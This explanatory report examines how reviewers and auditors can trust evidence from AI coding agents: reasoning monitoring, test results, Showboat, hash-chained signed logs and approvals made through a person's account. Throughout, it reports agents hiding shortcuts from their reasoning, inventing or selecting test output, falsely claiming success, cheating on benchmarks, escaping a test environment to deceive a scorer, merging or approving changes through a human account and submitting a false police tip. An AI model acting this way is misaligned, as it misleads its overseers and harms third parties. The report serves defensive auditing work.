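Training can make the reasoning less informative by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) discusses a case at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to score well without doing the task properly, such as writing code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

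*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's full safety report. Shortcut-related terms became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate. The model had therefore learned to mention shortcuts less often without taking fewer.

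This was a small training run, not part of any production model, and even at the end the model mentioned most of its shortcuts. Still, the result means that a reviewer who finds no mention of a shortcut in a trajectory has only weak evidence that the agent didn't take one.

Similar accidents may not always do this much damage. Some of OpenAI's training also let automatic graders see models' reasoning, but OpenAI's analysis found no sign that this made the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with this finding.

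Future trajectories may also contain less reasoning to examine. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers believe OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text.

### A reason as a claim to test

Incomplete reasoning can still be informative. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers found that a second model was very effective at detecting shortcuts when it could read the first model's reasoning. Researchers at METR also argue that written reasoning can be highly informative even when it is "unfaithful" by the standard of the hint tests.

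An agent's reasons also give a code reviewer something specific to check, because many of them are statements about the code. One example is "`set_quantity` leaves the old discount in place". Even if the agent copied the fix and invented that explanation afterwards, the reviewer can still confirm it by running the test on the old code and seeing $28.

The reviewer needs to check the agent's explanation, because a convincing one can make a bad patch look better. Estes and colleagues cite research on automated verifiers that read trajectories to choose between patches. The trajectories helped the verifiers choose, but the agent's reasoning could also mislead them.

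To check a statement about what the agent did, a reviewer needs the trajectory. Suppose the agent writes that it considered never storing the discount, but rejected the idea after examining the receipt code because receipts use the stored amount. The trajectory shows that a search returned one line from the receipt file and that the agent never opened the file. The claim that it examined the code is false, but receipts might still use the stored amount. To find out whether the agent was right to reject the idea, the reviewer has to open the receipt file.

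## Can the evidence be false, and who should produce it?

An agent can claim to have examined the code in the receipt file without ever opening it. It can also misreport its tests, which does more harm because reviewers use test results to check the agent's other claims.

### Four kinds of false evidence

The closing report on the cart fix contains the line "42 passed". If that line is misleading, one of four things may have happened:

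| Kind | What the agent did | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented output | It never ran the tests and wrote "42 passed" itself. | The log contains no test command. |
| Output from an older version | It ran the tests, then edited `set_quantity` again. | The log contains an edit after the last test run. |
| Selected output | It ran the tests in two groups and reported only the group that passed. | The log contains the other group. |
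| Altered check | It changed `== 27` to `< 30`, so the test passed at $28. | The diff contains the changed test. |

The test program really did print "42 passed" in every row except the one for invented output. None of this requires an intention to deceive. For example, an agent may make a small edit after a successful test run and not think to rerun the tests.

*AgentSWE*, which compared coding agents' final reports with the record of their work, found examples of the middle two kinds. Six of its nine unsupported reports came from tasks in which the agent had to build another agent. In four of those six, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. In a task about improving an existing agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash left out of its report four results that had become worse in the version it delivered. It also reported scores of zero in every round for two benchmark tasks, although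 its own record showed scores of 36 and 22 for one of them. That error made its work look worse.

Few user complaints about AI agents involve altered tests. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects public complaints about AI agents and sorts them with a language model. Of the 3,607 incidents it lists, 45 (1.2%) involve test tampering. Nobody has verified these reports, and the collection doesn't count sessions in which nothing went wrong, so the 1.2% doesn't measure how often agents tamper with tests. The collection also misses any tampering that users didn't notice.

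### Passing tests for files that did not exist

*Antigravity bug* (2026), a May 2026 post on Google's forum for AI developers, describes what looked like invented output from Google's Antigravity. The user had been working with Gemini 3 Flash for more than three hours when Antigravity displayed a diff covering seven files, two of them new. The user clicked "Accept all", and the agent then reported that it had implemented and verified the feature. Its report included the output of a test script, with three passing tests listed by name.

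The user searched the whole computer for the two new files and found neither. Git had no record of them, and the user concluded that none of the seven changes had reached the disk. That conclusion is not quite consistent with a later part of the post, which says the user had found an uncommitted change in one of the seven files.

When the user asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had entered a "simulated success loop" and had made up the test output after running the test command. The post's list of defects relies heavily on this answer, which is another claim by the same agent, written after the user had shown it the evidence. The agent also wrote that it could not see why its commands had appeared to succeed.

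Other explanations fit the user's observations just as well. The agent may have written the output without running any command. Or the tests may have run on a temporary copy of the project that Antigravity then failed to save. The output would then be genuine, but it would describe files the user never received. The harness's log of the test command could have shown which explanation was right. The post includes a debugging trace from an earlier crash, but not that log.

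This is one person's account, so it can't show how often such failures happen. Still, a false report can be easy to refute. This user needed only a file search, which did not depend on anything the agent had written.

### Showboat and the problem of editable evidence

Willison built a tool called Showboat so that agents could demonstrate their work with fewer opportunities to cheat. The agent uses it to assemble a document one piece at a time. For the cart, it could run:

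```
showboat init cart.md 'Cart discount fix'
showboat note cart.md 'Apply the coupon, then raise the quantity to three.'
showboat exec cart.md bash 'python show_total.py'
```

The first command creates the document and the second adds a comment by the agent. The third runs a script and adds the command and its output. Other commands add a screenshot (`image`) or remove the latest entry if something went wrong (`pop`). The agent chooses what to run, but Showboat copies the output, so the reader should get the actual output instead of the agent's description of it.

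However, the document is an ordinary text file, so the agent can edit it directly. Willison has seen agents do this instead of using Showboat, which could leave output in the document that doesn't match what happened. In the cart document, an agent could change "28" to "27" with one edit, and the entry would look like a genuine one. An agent can also use the `pop` command to remove a failed demonstration and try again, and the finished document won't show the failure.

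Showboat has a `verify` command that reruns everything and checks whether the output has changed, although Willison is not entirely convinced by its design. Running `verify` would catch the edited total. The reviewer or a CI service should run it, because an agent could also misreport the result. The reviewer still has to read the commands, since a `show_total.py` that only prints "27" would pass every time. A mismatch doesn't always mean tampering, because a command that prints the current time will give a different result on each run.

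Any log, test report or screenshot folder that the agent can write to has the same weakness. One remedy is for the harness to keep its own copy where the agent can't change it. Signatures, covered in the next section, can then help show whether anyone altered that copy later.

### How often agents wrongly report success

Two 2026 studies of coding agents that control robots offer direct measurements, because the researchers knew which tasks had failed.

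| Study | Agent | Failed attempts that the agent reported as successes |
|---|---|---|
| *RUIBench* (2026) | Claude Code | 82.1% |
| | Codex | 70.9% |
| *CodeActionBench* (2026) | OpenAI's Astra | 15.0% |
| | Two systems using Anthropic's Opus | 34.2% and 26.8% |

Differences in set-up may explain much of the gap between the studies. *CodeActionBench* told agents to stop when they had finished or could not proceed, and to state whether they had succeeded. Some attempts hit a limit before the agent made a statement, which lowers the percentages. One of the Opus systems made no statement in about 44% of its failed attempts. Astra also did better on honest reporting, correctly reporting failure in 70.0% of its failed attempts.

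The agents in *RUIBench* often had the evidence they needed to recognise that they had failed. A fresh model, given only the final camera images that the agent had already received, recognised the failure in 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims of success and 80.9% of Codex's. The agents had made most of these claims without looking at the scene again. Telling the agent when an individual action failed lowered the share of failures reported as successes only slightly, from 87.5% to 81.2%.

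These percentages probably don't carry over to pull requests, because a coding agent that reads a failed test gets clearer feedback than one that looks at a picture of a robot arm. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined real coding sessions for cases where an agent created a false impression of success, for example by presenting its work as more complete or better verified than it was. Such cases were rare but not negligible. Agents now write so much code that even a low rate per session adds up to many incidents. The study warns against using its results to compare models, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

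Rates of false success also don't count false evidence about work that succeeded. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* points out that a report on a successful task may still misdescribe what the agent observed or what its files contain. The cart fix could be correct even if the agent invented "42 passed", and the reviewer would then have approved it based on made-up evidence.

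Asking the agent whether it ran the tests is a weak safeguard. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, as Constantin reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026). All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) instead used a tool to search transcripts of past evaluations for cheating. People checked every case CAISI counted, but NIST, its parent agency, cautions that the search may have missed others.

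### What Gray Swan counts as cheating

The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to compare how often 20 models cheat at ordinary tasks. Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines scores from the tracker with others that Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

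| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These are rates of cheating, not of false evidence. According to Faisal, Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that undermines the goal, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report, but its terminal log could still have been entirely genuine.

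The margins of error are also wide. The range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences near the top of the table may be due to chance, but the gap between the top and the bottom is far too large for that. Gray Swan pays for its own public tests, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

A team could reasonably use these scores when choosing a model. They are less useful to someone reviewing a particular pull request, because an average doesn't show which runs involved cheating.

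### How much should a pass raise confidence?

The value of a passing test depends on how often a wrong fix would also pass. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cart's reviewer thinks the fix has a 70% chance of being correct before seeing any test results. A correct fix passes the test 98% of the time and occasionally fails for an unrelated reason, such as a slow network.

Out of 1,000 fixes like this one, 700 would be correct and 686 of those would pass. The other 300 would be wrong. If 60% of the wrong fixes pass, that adds 180 passes, for a total of 866. The chance that a passing fix is correct is then 686 out of 866, or about 79%. As a formula, where *q* is the share of wrong fixes that pass:

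```
confidence after a pass = (0.70 × 0.98) / (0.70 × 0.98 + 0.30 × q)
```

| How often a wrong fix passes | Correct fixes that pass | Wrong fixes that pass | Confidence after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 686 | 180 | 79% |
| 30% | 686 | 90 | 88% |
| 10% | 686 | 30 | 96% |
| The agent reports a pass whatever happens | 700 | 300 | 70% |

In the last row, the report doesn't change the reviewer's confidence. A fail-then-pass test is usually closer to the 10% row than the 60% row, because it has already detected the bug once.

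Occasional false reports reduce confidence most when the test is strong. If the agent reports a pass for one in five failed runs, confidence drops from 96% to 89% for the strongest test in the table, but only from 79% to 77% for the weakest. An independent rerun is therefore more useful for a strong test.

Rerunning a test guards against a false report, but it adds little new evidence that the fix is right, because a wrong fix that passed once will normally pass again. A different test can add more. If two tests each let through 30% of wrong fixes, and their errors are unrelated, passing both would raise confidence in the fix from 70% to about 96%. But if one agent wrote both tests from the same misunderstanding of the coupon rule, passing the second might add nothing.

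The result also depends on what the reviewer means by "correct". METR's maintainers rejected many AI-written patches that had passed their tests. The Decoder's *Half of AI written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the problems shifted from failed tests to poor code quality. Working code passes a test about as often whether it is clumsy or tidy, so a pass is hardly any evidence that a change is well written.

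### Who should produce the evidence?

Evidence is more independent when the agent has less control over it. The table ranks six sources from least to most independent and shows which kinds of false evidence each still allows. The fourth and fifth rows assume that every test runs on the exact version in the pull request.

| Source | Invented output | Older version | Selected output | Altered check |
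|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own words | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Output the agent pasted | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Output the harness captured | Prevented | Visible in the full log | Visible in the full log | Visible in the full log |
| A rerun on a clean machine | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented | Possible |
| The same rerun, with a check written by someone else | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented if the agent can't edit the check |
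| A machine-checked proof | Prevented if the reviewer reruns the checker | Possible if the proof concerns other code | Possible if the agent proves only the easy properties | Possible if the agent wrote the statement to be proved |

Unlike a plain "all tests pass", pasted output can be compared with the log word for word. Estes and colleagues propose software that checks that each step a summary cites exists and contains the quoted text. This would catch an invented "42 passed" but may miss a wrong conclusion drawn from a genuine line.

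Output captured by the harness is reliable only if the harness works properly and the agent can't write to the log. If Antigravity did run the user's tests on an unsaved copy, its log would have contained real passes for files the user didn't have.

A clean machine starts with only the proposed code and the software it depends on. Files left over from the agent's work therefore can't help the tests pass, and a reviewer can be sure which version ran. The agent should have no access to this machine. Faisal describes an extreme case from July 2026, in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be offline. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

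CI usually provides the clean machine, but it runs the tests in the pull request, including any the agent has weakened. The file that sets which tests CI runs is often in the same project, so the agent may be able to change that too. A project can reduce this risk by running its original tests against the new code and requiring a person to approve changes to tests or CI settings.

For the cart, the strongest test would come from a colleague who knows the coupon rule, writes the test before the agent starts and stores it where the agent can't edit it. A second agent could write the test instead, but it might make the same mistake if it worked from the same vague request. A later section covers agents that review other agents.

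A test can be independent of the agent but irrelevant to the fix, like the shop's original tests, which missed the bug. An agent-written test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code is better evidence about this fix, especially if CI runs it on both versions. The agent can still write tests and suggest commands, as long as something outside its control runs them and someone else decides whether they check the right thing. A colleague's time is scarcer than CI runs, so a reviewer might reserve it for changes such as the script that recalculates every saved cart.

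### What a machine-checked proof leaves to trust

A test covers particular cases, such as three items and a 10% coupon, while a proof can cover every case that meets its assumptions. For the cart, a proof might show that after any change of quantity, the discount equals the subtotal times the coupon rate, whatever the price, quantity or rate. A small program called a proof checker then verifies each step.

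Machine-checked proof deals with invented evidence unusually well. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model makes up nonsense while writing a proof, because the checker will reject it and the agent will have to try again. He would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review the code.

Until recently, such proofs took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The project started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which try to crash a program by feeding it large numbers of generated inputs. The researchers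 restated what each test was supposed to show as a mathematical property of the compiled program, the version a processor runs. Claude wrote the proofs, and the core of the Rocq proof checker verified them. Claude also patched bugs it found during the work.

The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where the tests call into the libraries. They show that each test program will exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 MB. The libraries could still have other bugs. For example, a library could calculate every discount wrongly without ever crashing.

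In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) examines what people must still trust to accept such a result. Because the proofs concern compiled programs, nobody has to trust the compiler, the tool that translates source code for the processor. But the proofs rely on mathematical descriptions of the processor and of Linux, and a mistake in either could undermine them. Keles wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties they have proved.

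The description of the program can also be wrong. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), written for a company that sells verification, cites a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal description of Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several computers. Claude essentially described the textbook version of the method Etcd uses. The description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's actual code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the code. Proving properties of the compiled program, as Anthropic did, avoids this particular mismatch.

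A proof may establish the wrong thing even when its description is accurate. Tolmach and Klaus describe a model that had to formalise a deliberately false step: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 45. The model restricted x to whole numbers of zero or more. No such number satisfies 3^x = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable. The checker would have accepted the proof, and only someone who read the statement could have noticed the problem.

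The cart has a simpler version of this problem. The proof that the discount always equals the subtotal multiplied by the coupon rate would be valid even if the shop had meant the coupon to cover only the first two items. The one-line statement being proved takes far less time to read than the proof, but someone who knows the coupon rule has to read that statement.

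## How is the record kept so that it can be audited later?

Suppose that four months after the cart fix, the shop's payment provider reports that a stranger is using the shop's secret key, which is stored in a settings file on the development machine. An auditor has to find out whether the agent opened that file during its run and whether it sent anything to an outside service, questions the reviewer who approved the fix had no reason to ask.

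### What an auditor asks

A reviewer decides on one change while the people involved still remember it. An auditor comes later, may work for another company, and often starts from an incident or a rule instead of the code. In the essay *The review queue is the bottleneck*, Khare, a developer of agent tools, lists six things that every pull request from an agent should show: the task, the context the agent used, its actions, its permissions, the checks and who accepted the risk. The table adapts this list to the cart fix and adds the model and outside systems.

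| Question | Possible entry for the cart fix | Does the diff show it? |
|---|---|---|
| What did the developer request? | "Fix the coupon total when the quantity changes" | No |
| Which model and harness ran? | The exact version of each | No |
| What could the agent do? | Allowed: edit code, run tests. Denied: merge, use the live database | No |
| Which commands ran? | Fourteen commands, one of which printed the settings file | Only the resulting edits |
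| Which outside systems did it touch? | The payment provider's test service | No |
| What checked the work? | A CI run on commit `4f1c2ab` | Only which tests changed |
| Who approved it? | The reviewer's name, the time and the version approved | No |

Reading a secret or calling a service changes no code, so the diff doesn't show it, just as it didn't show the emptied table of saved carts in the earlier example. The agent could have printed the payment key, sent it to a stranger's website and still submitted the same five lines. Giving the agent the same request again wouldn't show what it did the first time, because it might act differently.

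Permissions need their own entry because a log of actions doesn't show which actions were allowed. In Khare's example, an agent is allowed to generate a database migration but not to apply it. An auditor who sees only that the migration generator ran can't tell whether the agent stayed within its limits.

### Capturing the run

Kainan and Hershman (2026) propose a format for such records in *Agentic process evidence*. Both work for JFrog, which has a commercial interest in the idea because it sells a registry that could store the records. The paper describes a design but doesn't report any use of it.

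The record starts with a log of each agent session. Software attached to the harness can receive a notice of every prompt, tool call and reply, or it can read the transcript the harness already keeps. A proxy, a program that all calls to the model and tools must pass through, can also log the session. Each log entry has an identifier, a time and a type, and entries for tool calls also include the arguments and result.

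Each method records only the activity that passes through it. If the agent runs `python show_total.py`, the harness records the command and its output, but if the script contacts the payment provider without printing anything, the harness has no record of the contact. A team that wants a list of the outside systems the agent's code contacts therefore also needs a network log.

Kainan and Hershman want both the log store and the signing key out of the agent's reach. They cite an independent review of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment. The review found spoofed tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

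### Making later edits visible

Someone with access to the log store could still change an entry after the run. A hash makes such a change detectable. It is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a piece of data, and changing even one character of the data produces a different fingerprint. In a hash chain, the calculation for each entry also includes the previous entry's hash:

```
hash of entry n = H(hash of entry n-1, content of entry n)
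```

Here is a chain for part of the cart run, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developer's request | None | `a41f` |
| 2 | Printed the settings file | `a41f` | `7c09` |
| 3 | Edited `set_quantity` | `7c09` | `e2b5` |
| 4 | Ran the tests, 42 passed | `e2b5` | `19d8` |

If someone changes entry 2 to "Searched for discount", its hash is no longer `7c09`, so it doesn't match the value stored in entry 3. To hide the edit, they would have to recalculate every later hash, and the last one would no longer be `19d8`. The auditor therefore needs a copy of `19d8` stored where the editor couldn't change it. Without it, a fully recalculated chain would look valid, and so would a chain with its last entries cut off.

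Kainan and Hershman use a simpler method, with one hash for each complete session log. Any later edit changes that hash, but the auditor can't tell which entry changed. Their system creates the signed statement only after the commit exists, so the statement may not reveal an edit made before then. With a chain, the harness can send each hash to another machine during the run.

A digital signature connects the record to whoever produced it. The signer uses a private key to calculate a value from the exact contents of a statement, and anyone with the matching public key can check that value. An attestation is a signed statement that ties an event to an exact version of the code. It can identify that version by its Git commit identifier, a hash that depends on the contents of the files and on the previous commit.

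### A signed statement for the cart

Kainan and Hershman build their statement on in-toto, an existing format for attestations. The real files use a structured data format called JSON. A simplified version for the cart might contain:

```
subject            commit 4f1c2ab
processType        code-development
providers          harness and version, model requested, model used
sessionsLogs       address and SHA-256 hash of each log
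tools              Read, Write, Shell
contextArtifacts   the shop's coding guidelines, with their hash
requirements       SHOP-212, "Fix the coupon total"
result             COMPLETED
owner              developer@shop.example
reviewers          colleague@shop.example
timestamps         start and end of the work
```

SHA-256 is a widely used hash function. The signature covers every field, including the hashes of the logs, so it also protects the logs indirectly.

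Several things an auditor wants are optional or missing. The format requires the harness's name and version but not the model's. It has no standard fields for permissions or test results, and `COMPLETED` means only that the work ended normally. A team would have to add those details or find them in the session logs. In the paper's own example of a developer working with an agent, the owner and the reviewer are the same person, so a name in the `reviewers` field doesn't prove that a second person reviewed the work.

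Before a merge or deployment, a separate program can fetch the statement, verify the signature and compare each log with its hash. It blocks the change if anything is missing or doesn't match. On GitHub, this check must report a failure when the statement is missing, because GitHub lets a change through if a required check reports that it was skipped.

People can also use the records to answer questions that nobody had at the time. If a tool turns out to be malicious, the organization can list every session that used it and then every commit those sessions affected, which it couldn't do from an ordinary change history.

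The link to the commit can break, though, because developers often rewrite commits before merging, and each rewrite produces a new identifier. Kainan and Hershman therefore recommend attesting the commit that reaches the main branch. Many teams also "squash" a pull request, which combines its commits into a new one. The reviewer would then have approved `4f1c2ab` while the shop runs a commit with a different identifier, so the record needs both identifiers.

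### What a signature proves

A valid signature on the cart record shows that someone with the signing key produced it and that nobody has changed it since. The signature would still be valid even if none of the 42 tests changed the quantity in a discounted cart. Kainan and Hershman note that a signature doesn't show that a signed statement is true or includes every relevant fact.

A signature also can't prevent someone from deleting the record. If the developer used a second agent that wasn't connected to the logging system, the record would have no trace of that session, and the signature would still be valid. If the agent can use the signing key, the record's origin is also in doubt, because the agent could sign a log it had written itself.

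Kainan and Hershman also suggest having a model read the logs, judge whether the agent followed the company's written policies, and sign the verdict. An auditor could then confirm which model judged the logs, but would still have to decide whether to believe the verdict.

### GitHub's session logs

GitHub already links its own agent's commits to session logs. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot is the author of every commit its cloud agent makes, and the person who started the task is the co-author. Since March 2026, each commit message has also included an `Agent-Logs-Url` line. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) describes it as a permanent link to the full session logs, for use in code review or a later audit.

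The logs show Copilot's reasoning and the tools it used. GitHub (2026) added the output of team-defined setup steps to the logs, so an auditor can check how the agent's environment was configured.

Whether users can delete an agent's log depends on where the agent ran. GitHub's *Managing agent sessions* explains that users can archive cloud sessions but not delete them. They can delete local sessions, such as those from the command line or a code editor. If the shop's developer had run the cart fix from an editor, she could have deleted the session that printed the payment key.

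Copilot's commits are signed, and GitHub marks them as "Verified". The signature protects the link to the log but not the log's contents. The documentation doesn't mention a hash of the log in the commit, so an auditor has to trust that GitHub has kept the log unchanged. That may be good enough for many teams, since neither the agent nor the developer controls GitHub's storage. Kainan and Hershman's format would let the auditor check for changes independently.

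### Approvals through a person's account

An approval record can be intact and still mislead an auditor about who made the decision. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes this problem at Bashi AI, a London startup whose software helps credit funds analyse borrowers, where Manji is technical lead of a three-person engineering team. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, which examines an organisation's controls against criteria from the American accounting institute AICPA. It planned to show that someone other than the author had approved each software change, as evidence that it controlled those changes.

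Manji, the technical lead, ran many Claude Code sessions at once, mostly through Manji's GitHub account. When a colleague opened a pull request, one session reviewed it, checked that the tests had passed and submitted an approval from that account. GitHub recorded this as an ordinary approval by Manji.

To find out how often this happened, Manji compared GitHub's records with saved transcripts of the sessions. Between 3 and 16 October 2026, the team merged 263 pull requests into the main branch, not counting automatic dependency updates. All of them had an approval from a second account and a passing test run on the exact version merged. But for 71 (27%), an agent had submitted the only valid approval through Manji's account. In 57 of those, an agent had also worked on the change, although the record showed one person checking another's work.

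Manji decided on some of the approvals for the 71 changes and told a session to submit them, but left others to the sessions. Manji kept no record of which were which. The remaining 192 approvals came from the engineers' accounts, and agents helped with some of those too. One engineer reported that agents read the diff and drafted the review, while the engineer checked their findings and decided what to post.

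The 71 approvals weakened the evidence the company had chosen to offer, but they didn't automatically break SOC 2's rules, which don't require a second person to review each change. By the end of the study, 43 of the approved changes had reached production. Manji expects an auditor to test them there and plans to tell the auditor about the agents' role.

The transcripts also revealed events that the ordinary records hid or got wrong:

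| What the records suggested | What the transcripts or reviewers added |
|---|---|
| The main branch required an approval | On 29 September, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged a pull request and restored the rule ten seconds later. |
| Four merges had passed their tests | The merge script had read the wrong status. Three had failed, and the fourth had no test run before the merge. |
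| The technical lead merged seven pull requests | An agent merged them in 58 seconds. For six, the tests on the merged version started only afterwards. |
| An engineer approved two pull requests | The engineer had approved them on condition of a later fix, and they were merged without it. |

The seven quick merges didn't break the company's rule, because they went into working branches that the rule didn't cover. The tests later passed, and an engineer approved the combined change before it reached the main branch.

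GitHub showed only the current protection settings, and the company's plan didn't let Manji access GitHub's audit log through the API. The history of the settings therefore came from the transcripts and the team's own change log. Agents had helped write that log, which had also recorded the four false passes.

Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts and counting only approvals from people. Separate accounts aren't enough, because on GitHub an agent with permission to open pull requests can also submit reviews. A project can require approval from a "code owner" and list only people as owners. The same people should control the protection settings. Manji also wants people to record their decisions through a channel that agents can't use. Like a test result, a recorded decision is stronger evidence when the agent had no control over it.

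Three days after the study ended, the agents were still using Manji's account, so these proposals are untested. The study covers only one startup, so it can't show how common the practice is elsewhere. Its author directed the agents, and no auditor has assessed the evidence.

### Secrets, storage and staff privacy

A complete log copies whatever the agent read. If the agent printed the settings file, the log contains the payment key, and everyone with access to the log can see it. Khare argues that prompt logs reveal too much and explain too little, and prefers a short "context receipt" listing the files the agent read, the documents it consulted and its assumptions. The list of files would show that the agent had opened the settings file but wouldn't contain another copy of the key. The harness should produce that list, because the agent could leave out the settings file.

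Removing a secret from a log after hashing it makes the log look altered. There are two ways around this:

- The harness can replace known secrets with a placeholder before it calculates the hash. This fails for secrets it doesn't recognise.
- The harness can hash the content of each entry separately and build the chain from those hashes. The shop could then delete the content of entry 2 but keep its hash, and the rest of the chain would still verify. For a short secret, the harness should mix in a random value and delete it with the content, or someone could guess the secret by hashing one possibility after another.

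Neither method makes an exposed key safe again, so the shop should still replace it.

Logs also take up space, so teams must decide how long to keep them. Manji's machine held about 2,240 session files, nearly all from a single month. Claude Code deletes transcripts after about 30 days, so it had already deleted those from the first eight weeks of the study. With the same setting, the cart log would have been deleted three months before the payment provider called. A team could keep the small signed statements for years and the full logs for a shorter time. Once the full logs were deleted, an auditor could still see who owned the change and which tools the agent had used, but not whether the agent had printed the settings file.

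A log of the agent's work also records what the developer asked for, how often she corrected the agent and when she was working. By default, GitHub lets anyone with access to a repository see its Copilot cloud sessions, while local sessions stay private unless the developer shares them. These settings control who can open a session but don't limit how an employer uses it. A company that keeps logs for audits could restrict access to auditors, record each time someone opens a log, and prohibit using the logs to judge developers' performance.

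### Records that nobody reads

A record can exist for months before anyone notices what it contains. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude acted in unintended ways on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In one case, the company had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, the model used the form on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder to submit a false tip.

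Anthropic and the police both had a record of the tip, but neither noticed it at first. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found it in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the tip. The police learned of it on 7 October, when Anthropic told them. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded.

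Anthropic considers the real-world impact of the cases in its report minimal. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the police called the delay "unacceptable". The model's instructions prohibited it from logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but not from submitting forms. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

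This test involved web browsing rather than coding, but companies that run many coding agents will also have more logs than people can read. Automatic searches can help, but they can miss things. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The search found three incidents but left out a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the omission in August and only then found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in one of those transcripts.

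Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, about 2% of the total, and found no further incidents of similar or greater severity. The shop could do something similar on a small scale by setting an alert for any command that opens the settings file. With that alert, it would have known about the exposed key on the day of the run.

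### What the rules require

None of the rules discussed by Kainan and Hershman or by Manji specifically requires a company to keep a coding agent's session logs for each software change. The table summarises what the rules do require.

| Rule or standard | What it requires | What it means for coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | Automatic logs for high-risk AI systems, normally kept for at least six months | Doesn't automatically cover a tool used to develop other software |
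| EU Cyber Resilience Act | A list of a product's software components and a process for handling vulnerabilities | Doesn't specify a session log |
| SOC 2, criterion CC8.1 | Controlled authorisation, testing, approval and implementation of changes | Leaves the choice of evidence to the company |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A documented AI policy and the controls an organisation selects | Doesn't specify a session log |
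| OWASP AI Security Verification Standard | Logs of AI interactions, and audit logs of critical actions that identify the approver | Doesn't require a link between a log and a commit |

The AI Act comes closest to requiring logs of a coding agent's work. Article 12(1) requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. This applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, as listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by the product laws in Annex I. The requirement covers the high-risk system while it is in operation, so if a company used a coding agent to build such a system, the finished system would need logs, but the Act wouldn't automatically require logs of the agent's work. Kainan and Hershman stress that each organisation has to determine whether its own use counts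 as high-risk.

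## Does more evidence lead to better review decisions?

The reviewer of the cart fix could now have a terminal log, two screenshots, a written rationale, a table of requirements and a signed record of the run, all for a five-line diff. Reading everything might take half an hour, which few reviewers have for a small fix, and studies suggest that some extra evidence doesn't improve the decision.

### How much agent work do people review?

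Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no review activity on 61% of the 33,596 agent-written pull requests in AIDev's original curated set. Other agents were the only reviewers of about 23%, and people visibly took part in reviewing the remaining 16%. Someone may still have read some of the 61%, because a maintainer can look at a change and merge it without commenting.

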